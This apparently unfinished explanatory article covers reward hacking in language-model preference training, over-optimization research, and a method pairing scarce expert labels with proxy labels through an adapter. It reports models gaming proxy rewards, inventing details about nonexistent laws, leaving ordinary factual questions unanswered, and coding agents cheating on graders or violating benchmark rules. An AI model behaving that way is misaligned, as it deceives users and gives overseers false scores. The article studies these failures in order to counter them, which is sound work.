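# Combining scarce expert data with plentiful proxy data to counter reward hacking in language models

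## Reward hacking, and why adding expert examples to the pile does not cure it

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text, then learns to favor answers that someone has judged to be good. The second stage can use tens of thousands of judgments, but experts, such as senior doctors for medical answers, are few and expensive. Most of the judgments therefore come from crowd workers, students or other language models, which agree with the experts only part of the time.

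The standard example of reward hacking involves length. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) points out that human raters tend to prefer the longer of two answers even when it is less informative. A model trained on their choices writes longer, better-formatted answers that only look more helpful. The skew in the raters' choices can be tiny. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a human preference dataset in which the preferred responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Training can greatly magnify such a skew, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). In one set-up tested in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens (words or pieces of words) over a training run.

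The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimizes. *Reward hacking* means raising that score while quality, as an expert would judge it, stays the same or falls. The score is based on *proxy data*, which are cheap, plentiful judgments that are partly wrong. *Expert data* are scarce judgments from a source treated as correct. Pooling the two kinds of data and training on all of it does not cure reward hacking, because of how training uses each label.

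### From preference pairs to a trained model

Raters usually compare. They see a prompt and two responses and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. To turn pairs into a score, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater picking A over B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

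$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Solving the formula for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds that raters pick A. If they pick A half the time, the gap is 0. If they pick A 90% of the time, it is ln 9, or about +2.20, and at 20% it is about −1.39. Because the formula depends only on the gap, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences.

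A reward model is a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, the reward. Developers train it by minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose, $y_l$ the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ the S-shaped function in the first formula. For a type of comparison that recurs in the data, this loss is lowest when the model's gap equals the log-odds of the choices in the data. The reward model reproduces whatever mixture of opinions went in.

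Next comes reinforcement learning. Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*, written $\pi$. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses like the starting model's, and its scores become less trustworthy further out. The objective has an exact solution:

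$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by an exponential of that response's reward, and a smaller $\beta$ makes differences in reward change the probabilities more.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this solution around. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can afford to compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

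$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. This makes it simpler to run, but errors in the labels still affect the policy, because it encodes the reward gap that a reward model would have learned.

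### The over-optimization curve

The classic measurement of what happens when training pushes hard on such a reward is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they appointed a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge, a stand-in for the expert. It labelled 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the small models while the gold judge kept a separate score. At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

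$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. The stretch beyond the peak is *over-optimization*.

Part of the explanation is the winner's curse, familiar from auctions, in which whoever picks the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the simplest case, in which a system samples many responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. But ordinary noise cannot explain why the true reward eventually falls. Gao and colleagues showed that if the proxy were the true reward plus well-behaved independent noise, the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. A fall requires worse errors, such as ones concentrated in the responses that optimization favors.

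Not every imperfect proxy produces a hump. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes, including steady improvement and immediate decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that differs from the true reward by a constant. It ranks all outputs exactly as the true reward does, so selecting the outputs it scores highest does no harm.

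The curve is still easy to find with current methods. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to satisfy medical rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a cheap judge model checks. Every 20 training steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, graded the same answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also a model and no doubt has its own biases, but a fixed bias would shift all its scores up or down, so it could not explain a rise followed by a fall.

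Sometimes the gold score stalls rather than collapses, as Wang and colleagues found in their experiments with small policies. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score. They credit the KL penalty with preventing a collapse. The policies still learned bad habits, which varied with the reward model. When asked about laws, novels and companies that do not exist, policies trained against a Qwen-based reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Policies trained against a Llama-based one left most ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

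DPO does not avoid this problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality also rises and then falls with further optimization under DPO and two related methods. The most loosely constrained runs peaked after only a quarter of the data. Correcting for length did not remove the pattern.

All of these are laboratory set-ups. Deployed coding models are often trained on scores from an automatic grader such as a test suite, and their reward hacking looks like ordinary cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested frontier coding models, though not OpenAI's GPT models, on hard, unseen problems. It found that nearly every one tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, mostly on the hardest problems. Across five suites of agent tasks, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*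 (2026) found that violation rates generally rose from one model release to the next, until GPT-6-Astra and Fable-5.1. Those raw rates also depend on how many opportunities for violations each task offers, so they are better evidence of a trend than of any one model's tendency to break rules.

A comparison of two older models suggests that training is a cause of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model but were trained differently after that. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%.

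### What one can do without an expert

Most remedies limit how much the policy can exploit the proxy, and they need no expert data. A small example shows how much they can help. Suppose that on one type of comparison, the expert prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but the proxy raters prefer A only 20% of the time. On another type, both prefer answer C to answer D 90% of the time. A reward model trained on the proxy data learns a reward gap of −1.39 for A over B, which has the wrong sign, and +2.20 for C over D, which is correct.

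Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either member of each pair. By the formula for the best policy, a model trained with a penalty of $\beta = 1$ writes A 20% of the time and C 90% of the time. Raising the penalty to $\beta = 10$ brings A back up to 47%, but C drops to 55%, so most of the benefit the proxy data could have provided is lost. Lowering it to 0.1 reduces A to about one in a million. Because the same penalty applies to the whole proxy, raising it weakens the sound part along with the unsound part.

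Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the general version in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The quality lost by optimizing the proxy depends on an exponential of the proxy's error divided by $\beta$, so quality falls quickly as the penalty is loosened. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like stopping training early, changing where on the curve a run ended up but not the curve itself, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write in *Helping or Herding?* that "KL regularization does not directly address reward model errors."

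Eisenstein and colleagues studied ensembles, in which several reward models score each response and training uses the average or a more cautious summary. If the models err in different ways, the errors partly cancel. They found that ensembles were more robust than single reward models, particularly when the members came from separate pretraining runs. But hacking persisted wherever all the members made the same mistake, as with assistants that overused formulaic answer formats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that is best for the *average* reward model, so if the average is biased, the policy is too. In the example above, ten reward models trained on data from the same raters would all learn roughly −1.39, so their average would also be roughly −1.39.

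Newer regularizers also help only partly. Yang and colleagues scored each training step on a random subset of the rubric, so that no single criterion was always there to exploit. Dropping about half the criteria reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4, which is still large.

Another option is to correct for a specific known bias, such as a bias toward length, but longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two length corrections made rewards less dependent on length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, now overcorrect, penalizing verbosity so much that they score short wrong answers above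 correct ones.

Zhu and colleagues describe proxy data as having a true part, which moves the policy toward the expert's, and a false part, which moves it away. Methods without expert data are, in their words, "blind to the true and false parts". The proxy labels don't show which of the two gaps, −1.39 or +2.20, is the mistake, and only the expert can determine that.

### Pooling the two kinds of data

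Suppose the developer buys 100 expert labels comparing A with B and adds them to 9,900 proxy labels on the same type of comparison. The expert picks A in 90 of the 100 pairs, and the proxy raters pick A in 1,980 of theirs. In the pooled data, A wins 2,070 times out of 10,000, a preference of 0.207. The reward model therefore learns a gap of ln(0.207/0.793), or about −1.34, while the expert's labels alone would give +2.20. The proxy labels alone would give −1.39, so adding the expert's labels moves the gap by 0.04.

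Zhu and colleagues make the same point in general terms: a policy trained on the union of the two datasets ends up close to the proxy policy because proxy data are more abundant. Adding more proxy data would make the problem slightly worse. The pooled estimate is also very precise, which may be its worst feature, because the usual signs of an unreliable fit are missing.

The natural fix is to count each expert pair more than once. The table shows the results for several weights. The last column gives the standard error, the typical size of the random error from having a limited number of labels.

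| Weight on each expert pair | Pooled preference for A | Learned reward gap | Standard error of the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | −1.34 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.264 | −1.02 | 0.005 |
| 99 | 0.550 | +0.20 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.837 | +1.64 | 0.027 |
| Expert pairs only | 0.900 | +2.20 | 0.030 |

The estimated gap has the correct sign only if each expert pair counts for at least about 75 proxy pairs. As the weight grows, the bias disappears, but the estimate also becomes less precise because it comes to depend on only the 100 expert labels, however many proxy pairs there are. With expert pairs alone, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.5 to 2.9, which corresponds to a preference between 82% and 95%.

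That tradeoff is worthwhile for A against B, where the developer should drop the proxy labels. For C against D it wastes useful data, because the proxy raters agree with the expert and using all 10,000 labels at face value would cut the standard error from 0.030 to 0.003. A single weight for the whole dataset therefore cannot be right for both comparisons.

A budget of 100 labels also has to cover more than one type of comparison. If there are 20 types, each gets only five labels. When the expert prefers A 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance that all five labels favor A, and the best-fitting gap between A and B is then infinite. When the expert prefers A only 60% of the time, the majority of the five labels favors B almost a third of the time.

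A real reward model does somewhat better than these tallies because it generalizes from one type of comparison to another, but how much better is uncertain at this scale. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons their reward models hardly improved on chance, and that training on the same pairs four times did not help. Today's models seem to need fewer comparisons. Wang and colleagues got about 80% accuracy from a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model with 3,000 pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the permitted KL divergence, whichever is smaller. A small dataset therefore justifies only a small departure from the starting model. However, their smallest dataset had 600 comparisons, so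 the experiments are weak evidence about datasets of 100.

A better scheme would use the 9,900 proxy labels to learn what the proxy and the expert have in common, and the 100 expert labels only to learn how they differ. Zhu and colleagues proved that this can reduce the number of expert labels needed, provided the proxy data meet four conditions.

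## Deciding whether proxy data can help, and fitting a small expert correction

Being right about most prompts is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proxy to satisfy the four conditions. The proxy's answer to a prompt must determine the expert's. If it does, the model needs expert data only to learn how to convert proxy answers into expert answers, and it can learn everything else from the proxy data.

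Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an experienced doctor as the expert and a medical student as the proxy. Two patients in their twenties describe a recurring morning headache in different words, and a third patient, aged 40, has a fever, nausea and back pain. The doctor and the student both group the two headache patients together and keep the third separate. The student blames the headaches on stress and prescribes painkillers, while the doctor knows that a morning headache can be a sign of a tumor and orders a blood test. The student has grouped the patients correctly but chosen the wrong treatment for one group, so a single lesson from the doctor corrects the student's advice to everyone in that group, however they word their complaint.

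### Why some expert data is indispensable

Let the expert policy $\pi^\dagger$ be the best policy under the expert's reward and the KL penalty, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the best policy under the proxy's reward and the same penalty. Training on infinitely many proxy comparisons, covering every prompt and response, would recover the proxy's reward perfectly, and therefore $\tilde\pi$. If the two rewards differ by more than a constant for each prompt, $\tilde\pi$ is not $\pi^\dagger$, and more proxy data only give a more precise estimate of the wrong policy.

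Some expert data is necessary, whatever algorithm is used. Suppose two hospitals have identical medical students, but their senior doctors disagree about morning headaches. The students provide the same proxy data at both hospitals, so any method that uses only that data produces the same policy for both, and the policy is wrong for at least one of them. How much expert data is needed depends on what the proxy and the expert have in common.

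### The four conditions

*Shared level sets.* For any two prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_1) = \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_2) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_1) = \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_2)$$

A level set is a group of prompts for which a policy has the same probability distribution over responses. The condition holds if the student and the doctor sort patients into the same groups, even if they prescribe different treatments. Zhu and colleagues consider this reasonable for a medical student, since basic training includes picking out the relevant details of a patient's complaint. They would not expect it of crowd workers with no medical background.

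Only one direction of the "if and only if" matters. If the student distinguishes two kinds of patient whom the expert treats alike, the correction can still send both groups to the same treatment. But no correction based on the student's behavior can separate two kinds of patient whom the student treats alike and the expert distinguishes. The proof in the December 2024 preprint therefore uses only the requirement that patients who are alike to the proxy are alike to the expert, although the preprint's description of the condition in words gives the converse.

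*Image inclusion* requires that $\pi^\dagger(\mathcal{X}) \subseteq \tilde\pi(\mathcal{X})$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all prompts and a policy's image is the set of response distributions it produces across those prompts. The student must use every distribution the expert uses, though perhaps for the wrong patients. Because the condition applies to whole distributions, confidence matters too. A student who is never more than 80% sure of anything fails the condition if the expert is sometimes 95% sure.

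*Finite-dimensional encoding.* There are too many possible distributions over text to learn a map between them without simplification. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses, and a distribution has to assign a probability to each. But few of these responses are sentences, and fewer still are medical advice. The condition requires that $D$ numbers be enough to identify any distribution that the proxy or the expert actually uses. Formally, a one-to-one function $\phi: V \to \mathcal{P}_\mathcal{Y}$ maps a region $V$ of $D$-dimensional space into the space of distributions over responses, and its image contains both policies' images. The region has $D+1$ corners, so for $D=2$ it is a triangle. Neither $\phi$ nor its inverse may stretch distances by more than a fixed factor.

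*Lipschitz continuity.* The function that takes the proxy's response distribution for a prompt and returns the expert's must not be too steep. For some constant $L$,

$$d\big(\pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_1), \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid x_2)\big) \le L \, d\big(\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_1), \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x_2)\big)$$

The distance $d$ between two distributions is $\beta$ times the largest difference, over all responses, between their log-probabilities. If the student changes a dosage slightly from one patient to the next, the expert may change it by up to $L$ times as much. Zhu and colleagues doubt that preferences from a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk would meet this condition, and they rule out raters who deliberately mislead.

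The inequality already implies the useful half of the shared-level-sets condition. If the student responds identically to two prompts, the right side is zero, so the left side must be too. In their 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) slides, Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the level-set and Lipschitz conditions with the inequality. This leaves three conditions and drops the unneeded half of the level-set condition.

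### Splitting the policy and fitting the adapter

If the conditions hold, the proxy policy splits into three functions applied one after another:

$$\tilde\pi = \tilde\phi \circ \tilde\Theta \circ \tilde\tau$$

The encoder $\tilde\tau$ maps a prompt to $D+1$ nonnegative weights that sum to one. The linear layer $\tilde\Theta$ uses these weights to take a weighted average of the corners of $V$, which gives a point inside $V$. When $D=2$, for example, $V$ is a triangle, and equal weights give its center. The decoder $\tilde\phi$ then maps the weighted average to a distribution over responses.

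The main theorem is that the expert policy has the same parts, with one addition:

$$\pi^\dagger = \tilde\phi \circ \tilde\Theta \circ \bar\pi \circ \tilde\tau$$

The new function $\bar\pi$, the *adapter*, takes in one set of weights and returns another. In effect, it moves a patient from where the student would put them to where the expert would. Image inclusion ensures that the proxy's decoder can produce everything the expert would write. The level-set condition guarantees that each input to the adapter has a single correct output, and the Lipschitz condition keeps the adapter smooth enough to learn from few examples. The theorem holds for any way of splitting the proxy policy into such parts, which matters in practice because training will find one of many possible splits and nobody can control which.

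Training has two stages. In the first, the developer fits the encoder, linear layer and decoder together on the proxy pairs, using the DPO loss. In the second, the developer freezes all three, inserts the adapter, and fits only the adapter on the expert pairs with the same loss. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that using both datasets at once might be more efficient, but they keep the stages separate so they can count how many expert pairs are needed with and without the proxy data.

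Most practitioners know adapters like low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices throughout an existing network. The network can still use the whole prompt as it generates text. Here, however, the decoder gets information about the prompt only through $D$ numbers, and the adapter can only transform those numbers.

### A case with three groups of patients

Suppose a model must respond to every patient by either ordering tests or recommending painkillers. There are three equally common kinds of patient, and thousands of ways of describing each complaint. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the starting model be equally likely to give either response, so that a policy orders tests at the same rate as its rater prefers them. The table gives those rates for the expert and two students, along with what the adapter would produce from each student given unlimited expert data.

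| Complaint | Expert | Student 1 | Adapter on student 1 | Student 2 | Adapter on student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon headache | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Morning headache | 90% | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Fever and back pain | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Student 1 is wrong about two of the three complaints but satisfies all the conditions. The student gives each complaint a different rate, and the expert's three rates all occur among the student's. One number describes each response distribution, so $D = 1$, and $L$ is about 1.4.

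In stage one, the encoder learns from thousands of the student's comparisons which descriptions belong together. Stage two then only has to learn a table with three entries: 10% stays at 10%, 50% becomes 90%, and 90% becomes 50%. With 99 expert pairs, 33 for each complaint, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for the rates of 10% and 90% and about 9 points for the rate of 50%. The correction also applies to descriptions the expert has never seen. A model trained on the 99 expert pairs alone would also have to learn the grouping from them.

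Student 2 treats all headaches alike. This student's comparisons don't reward the encoder for separating morning headaches from afternoon ones, so in stage one it gives both the same code. The adapter must then return the same output for both kinds of patient. The expert's labels favor tests 90% of the time for half of these patients and 10% of the time for the other half, so the best fit is 50%. More expert data make that estimate more precise but don't lower the average loss on headaches, which stays at 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a policy that can tell the two kinds apart.

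The correction even does damage. Student 2 was right about afternoon headaches, and after the adapter the model orders tests for half of those patients. With these particular numbers the trained model ends up tossing a coin for everyone, exactly as the starting model did before any training. (Student 2 also fails image inclusion, because this student has no rate of 50%, but that is a lesser problem, since a decoder that can produce 10% and 90% can usually produce the values between.)

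A developer could repair the fault by unfreezing the encoder or by giving the adapter direct access to the prompt, since a pretrained language model surely represents the difference between morning and afternoon somewhere. But the model would then have to learn from the expert labels which of the many details in a prompt matter, and the purpose of the method was to learn that from plentiful proxy data.

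### The paper's own student

The student in the original example seems to resemble student 2. According to Zhu and colleagues, only the experienced doctor recognizes that a morning headache calls for more checks than a headache at another time of day, while the student naively attributes it to stress. The student would presumably blame stress for an afternoon headache too and prescribe the same painkillers. Because the expert treats the two cases differently, this would violate the half of the level-set condition that the proof needs. The problem doesn't appear in the illustration because neither headache patient has an afternoon headache.

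One possible defense is that the student's behavior differs slightly between the two cases. Suppose the student prefers painkillers to a blood test 92% of the time for afternoon headaches and 90% for morning ones, while the expert prefers painkillers 90% and 10% of the time. The conditions can then hold, but $L$ is about 10, because the student's two distributions are 0.22 apart by the distance defined above and the expert's are 2.20 apart. The adapter has to magnify the student's small difference tenfold, and it magnifies any error left over from stage one just as much. Just detecting the difference between 92% and 90% at two standard errors takes about 1,600 student comparisons for each kind of headache. Plentiful proxy data can supply that many, provided that the stage-one model does not smooth the difference away as noise.

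So the example does not quite show what it was meant to show, although the theorem is unaffected. The example also suggests that the condition will often fail in practice. Experts are valuable largely because they notice distinctions that others miss, and the adapter cannot correct a proxy that misses a distinction altogether.

### How many expert labels the theory promises

Zhu and colleagues derive two bounds on the number of expert pairs that are enough for learning. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable gap between a policy's loss on the pairs in hand and its loss on new ones. Leaving out a logarithm and a small term for the permitted chance of failure, the number with the proxy's parts already in place grows like

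$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{96\,K\sqrt{D}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}$$

and the number without any proxy data grows like

$$\frac{D'}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{48\,K\,E'\sqrt{D'}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D'}$$

Here $K$ measures how steep the functions are, and a steeper adapter makes it larger. $D'$ is the dimension of a general-purpose embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt. The constant $E'$ depends on that embedding and is much larger than one. The authors assume that $D'$ is much larger than $D$.

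The exponents matter far more than anything else in these formulas. They arise because the theory assumes only that the function is not too steep. Learning such a function requires information from every small region of its input space. If each region is a hundredth of the space wide, there are 100 regions in one dimension, 10,000 in two and a million in three. A steeper function needs smaller regions, which is why $K$ is inside the brackets. Raising $K$ tenfold, as might happen with the faintly discriminating student, multiplies the requirement by a thousand when $D = 3$.

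If the quantity in brackets is 100, the requirement is $100^3$, or a million, expert labels for $D = 3$ and $100^{30}$, or $10^{60}$, for $D' = 30$. The proxy data therefore reduces the requirement by a factor of $10^{54}$. But a million labels is still far out of reach for someone who has a hundred, and 100 is an optimistically low value for the quantity in brackets. With $D = 3$, $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula for the adapter gives more than a trillion expert pairs. The bounds describe how the difficulty grows with dimension and are unsuitable for planning how much expert data to collect.

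The comparison also does not prove that the proxy saves expert labels. The preprint states both results with $\Omega$, which by convention marks a lower bound, but the proofs establish numbers of pairs that are *sufficient*. A method with a smaller sufficient number does not necessarily need less data, because the larger number may be a loose estimate. Proving a saving would require a lower bound on learning without the proxy, and the preprint has none. The direction of the result is still believable, because some exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable when a function can have any shape.

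Real reward models start from a pretrained network that already represents much of what matters, so they do not have to learn arbitrary functions. If the reward is roughly a weighted sum of $d$ features of that network, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to $d$. Wang and colleagues obtained 80% accuracy from 3,000 pairs, which would be inexplicable if the true requirement were anywhere near $10^{60}$. The proxy therefore probably reduces the number of labels needed by a far smaller factor than the ratio of the two bounds, and in some tasks it may not reduce it at all.

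The theory also assumes that stage one is perfect. Its bound on the number of expert pairs applies only once the developer has the exact encoder, linear layer and decoder. Zhu and colleagues defend this as a reasonable approximation when proxy data vastly outnumber expert data. But stage one learns a policy from raw prompts, a problem in $D'$ dimensions, and a bound of the same type for that stage would require something like $10^{60}$ proxy pairs, far more than anyone could collect. In practice stage one will be good but not exact, and the theory does not show how its errors affect the final policy.

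### What the tests cover

The preprint contains no experiments and lists them as ongoing work. For the conference, Zhu and colleagues added an example they call a "tempered softmax". Their slides present it as a real-world application, but the data are synthetic. Each "prompt" is a list of five random numbers, and there are three possible responses. The expert's choice depends only on a single quantity computed from the five numbers, so $D = 1$. The proxy is the expert with all log-probabilities divided by a temperature of 5, which flattens its preferences. If the expert is nine times as likely to give one response as another, the proxy is only about 1.6 times as likely to.

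Such a proxy ranks the responses to every prompt correctly but is underconfident, and multiplying its log-odds by five fully corrects it. A developer could fit that one number with a handful of expert labels and no special architecture. The example shows that the conditions can hold together, but it is not evidence about length bias or invented facts, where the proxy ranks responses in the wrong order.

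Even in this mild case, image inclusion may not hold. For the proxy to reach odds of nine to one on some prompt, the expert must have odds of $9^5$, or about 59,000 to one, on that same prompt. Such prompts can exist in the synthetic example, because inputs drawn from a normal distribution have no upper limit, but they might not exist in a real set of medical questions.

Image inclusion is a much bigger obstacle for open-ended text. Read literally, it requires that the expert's responses to any prompt match the proxy's responses to some prompt, possibly a different one, with the same probabilities. That is plausible for triage, where every patient gets one of the same few treatments, but not for summaries. Suppose the proxy raters like long summaries and the expert likes short ones. The expert's policy writes a short summary of a particular article, and the proxy's policy writes nothing like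 it for any article. The preprint opens with length bias as its example, which on this reading fails the preprint's own condition.

The frozen decoder has the same problem. It generates its response from $D$ numbers without seeing the prompt, so for a task like summarization, $D$ would have to be large enough to encode the article's content, which would remove the advantage of a small $D$. The decoder could instead read the prompt and use the $D$ numbers only for qualities on which the proxy and the expert disagree, such as length, caution or level of detail. This may well work, but it is a different model, and the theorem does not cover it. Training on weak labels first and strong ones afterward has, however, worked in classification, where the task comes with a fixed set of answers.

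However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a proxy that fails them may still be useful. For example, Student 2 was right about afternoon headaches. A developer who knew that could keep the student's labels for those cases and use the expert's time for morning headaches.

### Checks on a candidate proxy

Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers use the conditions to guide how they collect feedback. Nobody can verify the conditions exactly, since they concern complete probability distributions over text, but a developer can look for violations, and the most damaging one is among the easiest to find. The expert does not need to label anything, only to list details that ought to change the answer, such as the time of day of a headache, a patient's pregnancy or the jurisdiction of a legal question. The developer writes pairs of prompts that differ only in one such detail, keeps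 the candidate responses the same, and collects proxy judgments on both versions. If the proxy's preferences do not change, the proxy does not distinguish the two versions, and an adapter cannot restore the distinction. About 200 proxy labels on each version are enough to detect a shift in preference from 50% to 60% at two standard errors.

That test finds only the distinctions the expert thought to mention. A second test, run after stage one, can find others and takes about 60 expert labels. The developer picks 30 comparisons that the stage-one model can hardly tell apart and gets two independent labels for each, either from two experts or from one who has had time to forget the first label. One label per comparison would not be enough, because the labels would split evenly whether the expert was undecided about every comparison or had firm but opposite views on two hidden groups of them.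 If the expert is undecided throughout, the two labels should match for about 15 of the 30 comparisons. If the expert has a 90% preference one way in half of the comparisons and the other way in the rest, they should match for about 25. A count near 25 means that the model has merged cases that the expert separates.

To check image inclusion, the developer can show the expert several responses from a policy trained on the proxy data and allow "none of these is acceptable" as an answer. If the expert often chooses it, the policy isn't producing what the expert wants, and demonstrations or written feedback will probably be a better use of the money than more comparisons. The developer can also compare how lopsided the expert and proxy preferences get. If the proxy preferences never exceed 70% on any prompt, they need at least rescaling.

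If the expert labels a few of the paired prompts, they can also be used to estimate $L$, by checking how far the expert's log-odds move when the proxy's move a little. With so few labels the estimate will be crude, but it only needs to distinguish a factor of 2 from a factor of 20. At 20, small errors in the proxy model will swamp the correction.

How much we can learn from any of these labels depends on which responses are compared. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), drawing on work by Pukdee and colleagues, explains that the number of labels needed to learn a correct ordering depends on the margin and connectivity of the comparisons. The margin is how much better the preferred response is, and a wide one leaves room for error in the estimates. Connectivity is how well the comparisons link the responses to one another. Near-ties between responses that appear in no other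 comparison are therefore a poor basis for judging a proxy.

The developer still needs to compare models directly on expert labels held back from training. With 100 expert pairs, the developer can train on 80, test on the other 20, and rotate until every pair has been used once for testing. The comparison should include a model trained only on the expert pairs, a model trained only on the proxy pairs, and the proxy model with its adapter. At an accuracy of around 75%, the standard error on 100 test pairs is about 4 percentage points, so a lead of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence of a real difference. It also helps to repeat the comparison with half as many expert pairs in training. If the adapter trained on 40 pairs does as well as the expert-only model trained on 80, the proxy data reduces the number of expert labels needed, as the theory predicts. If the expert-only model is the most accurate,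 the developer should drop the proxy data for that task or recruit proxy raters who notice more of what the expert notices.

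## Spending the expert budget: how many labels, from whom, and on which outputs

A developer who has found usable proxy data still has to decide how to divide the labeling budget between expert and proxy labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how that division affects accuracy. They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a question about a social situation is correct. The datasets' own answers served as expert labels. The proxy labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the model in training was Llama-3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters. They assumed that an expert label cost $1 and a proxy label 10 cents.

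Llama-3 8B was trained first on the proxy labels and then on the expert labels. Each stage ended when performance on held-out labels stopped improving, and those labels also counted toward the budget. The table gives the best mix for each of four budgets, averaged over three tasks.

| Budget | Share of labels from the proxy | Expert labels | Proxy labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 0 | 650 | 70% |
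| $257 | 90% | 135 | 1,217 | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 983 | 421 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 4,097 | 0 | 87% |

The label counts are estimates calculated from the prices and the published shares. With a budget of $257, a tenth of the labels cost $1 and the rest cost 10 cents, so the average label costs 19 cents and the budget buys about 1,353 labels. Because the published 90% share of 10-cent labels is rounded, the number of expert labels could be anywhere from about 90 to 165.

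### Three budget regimes

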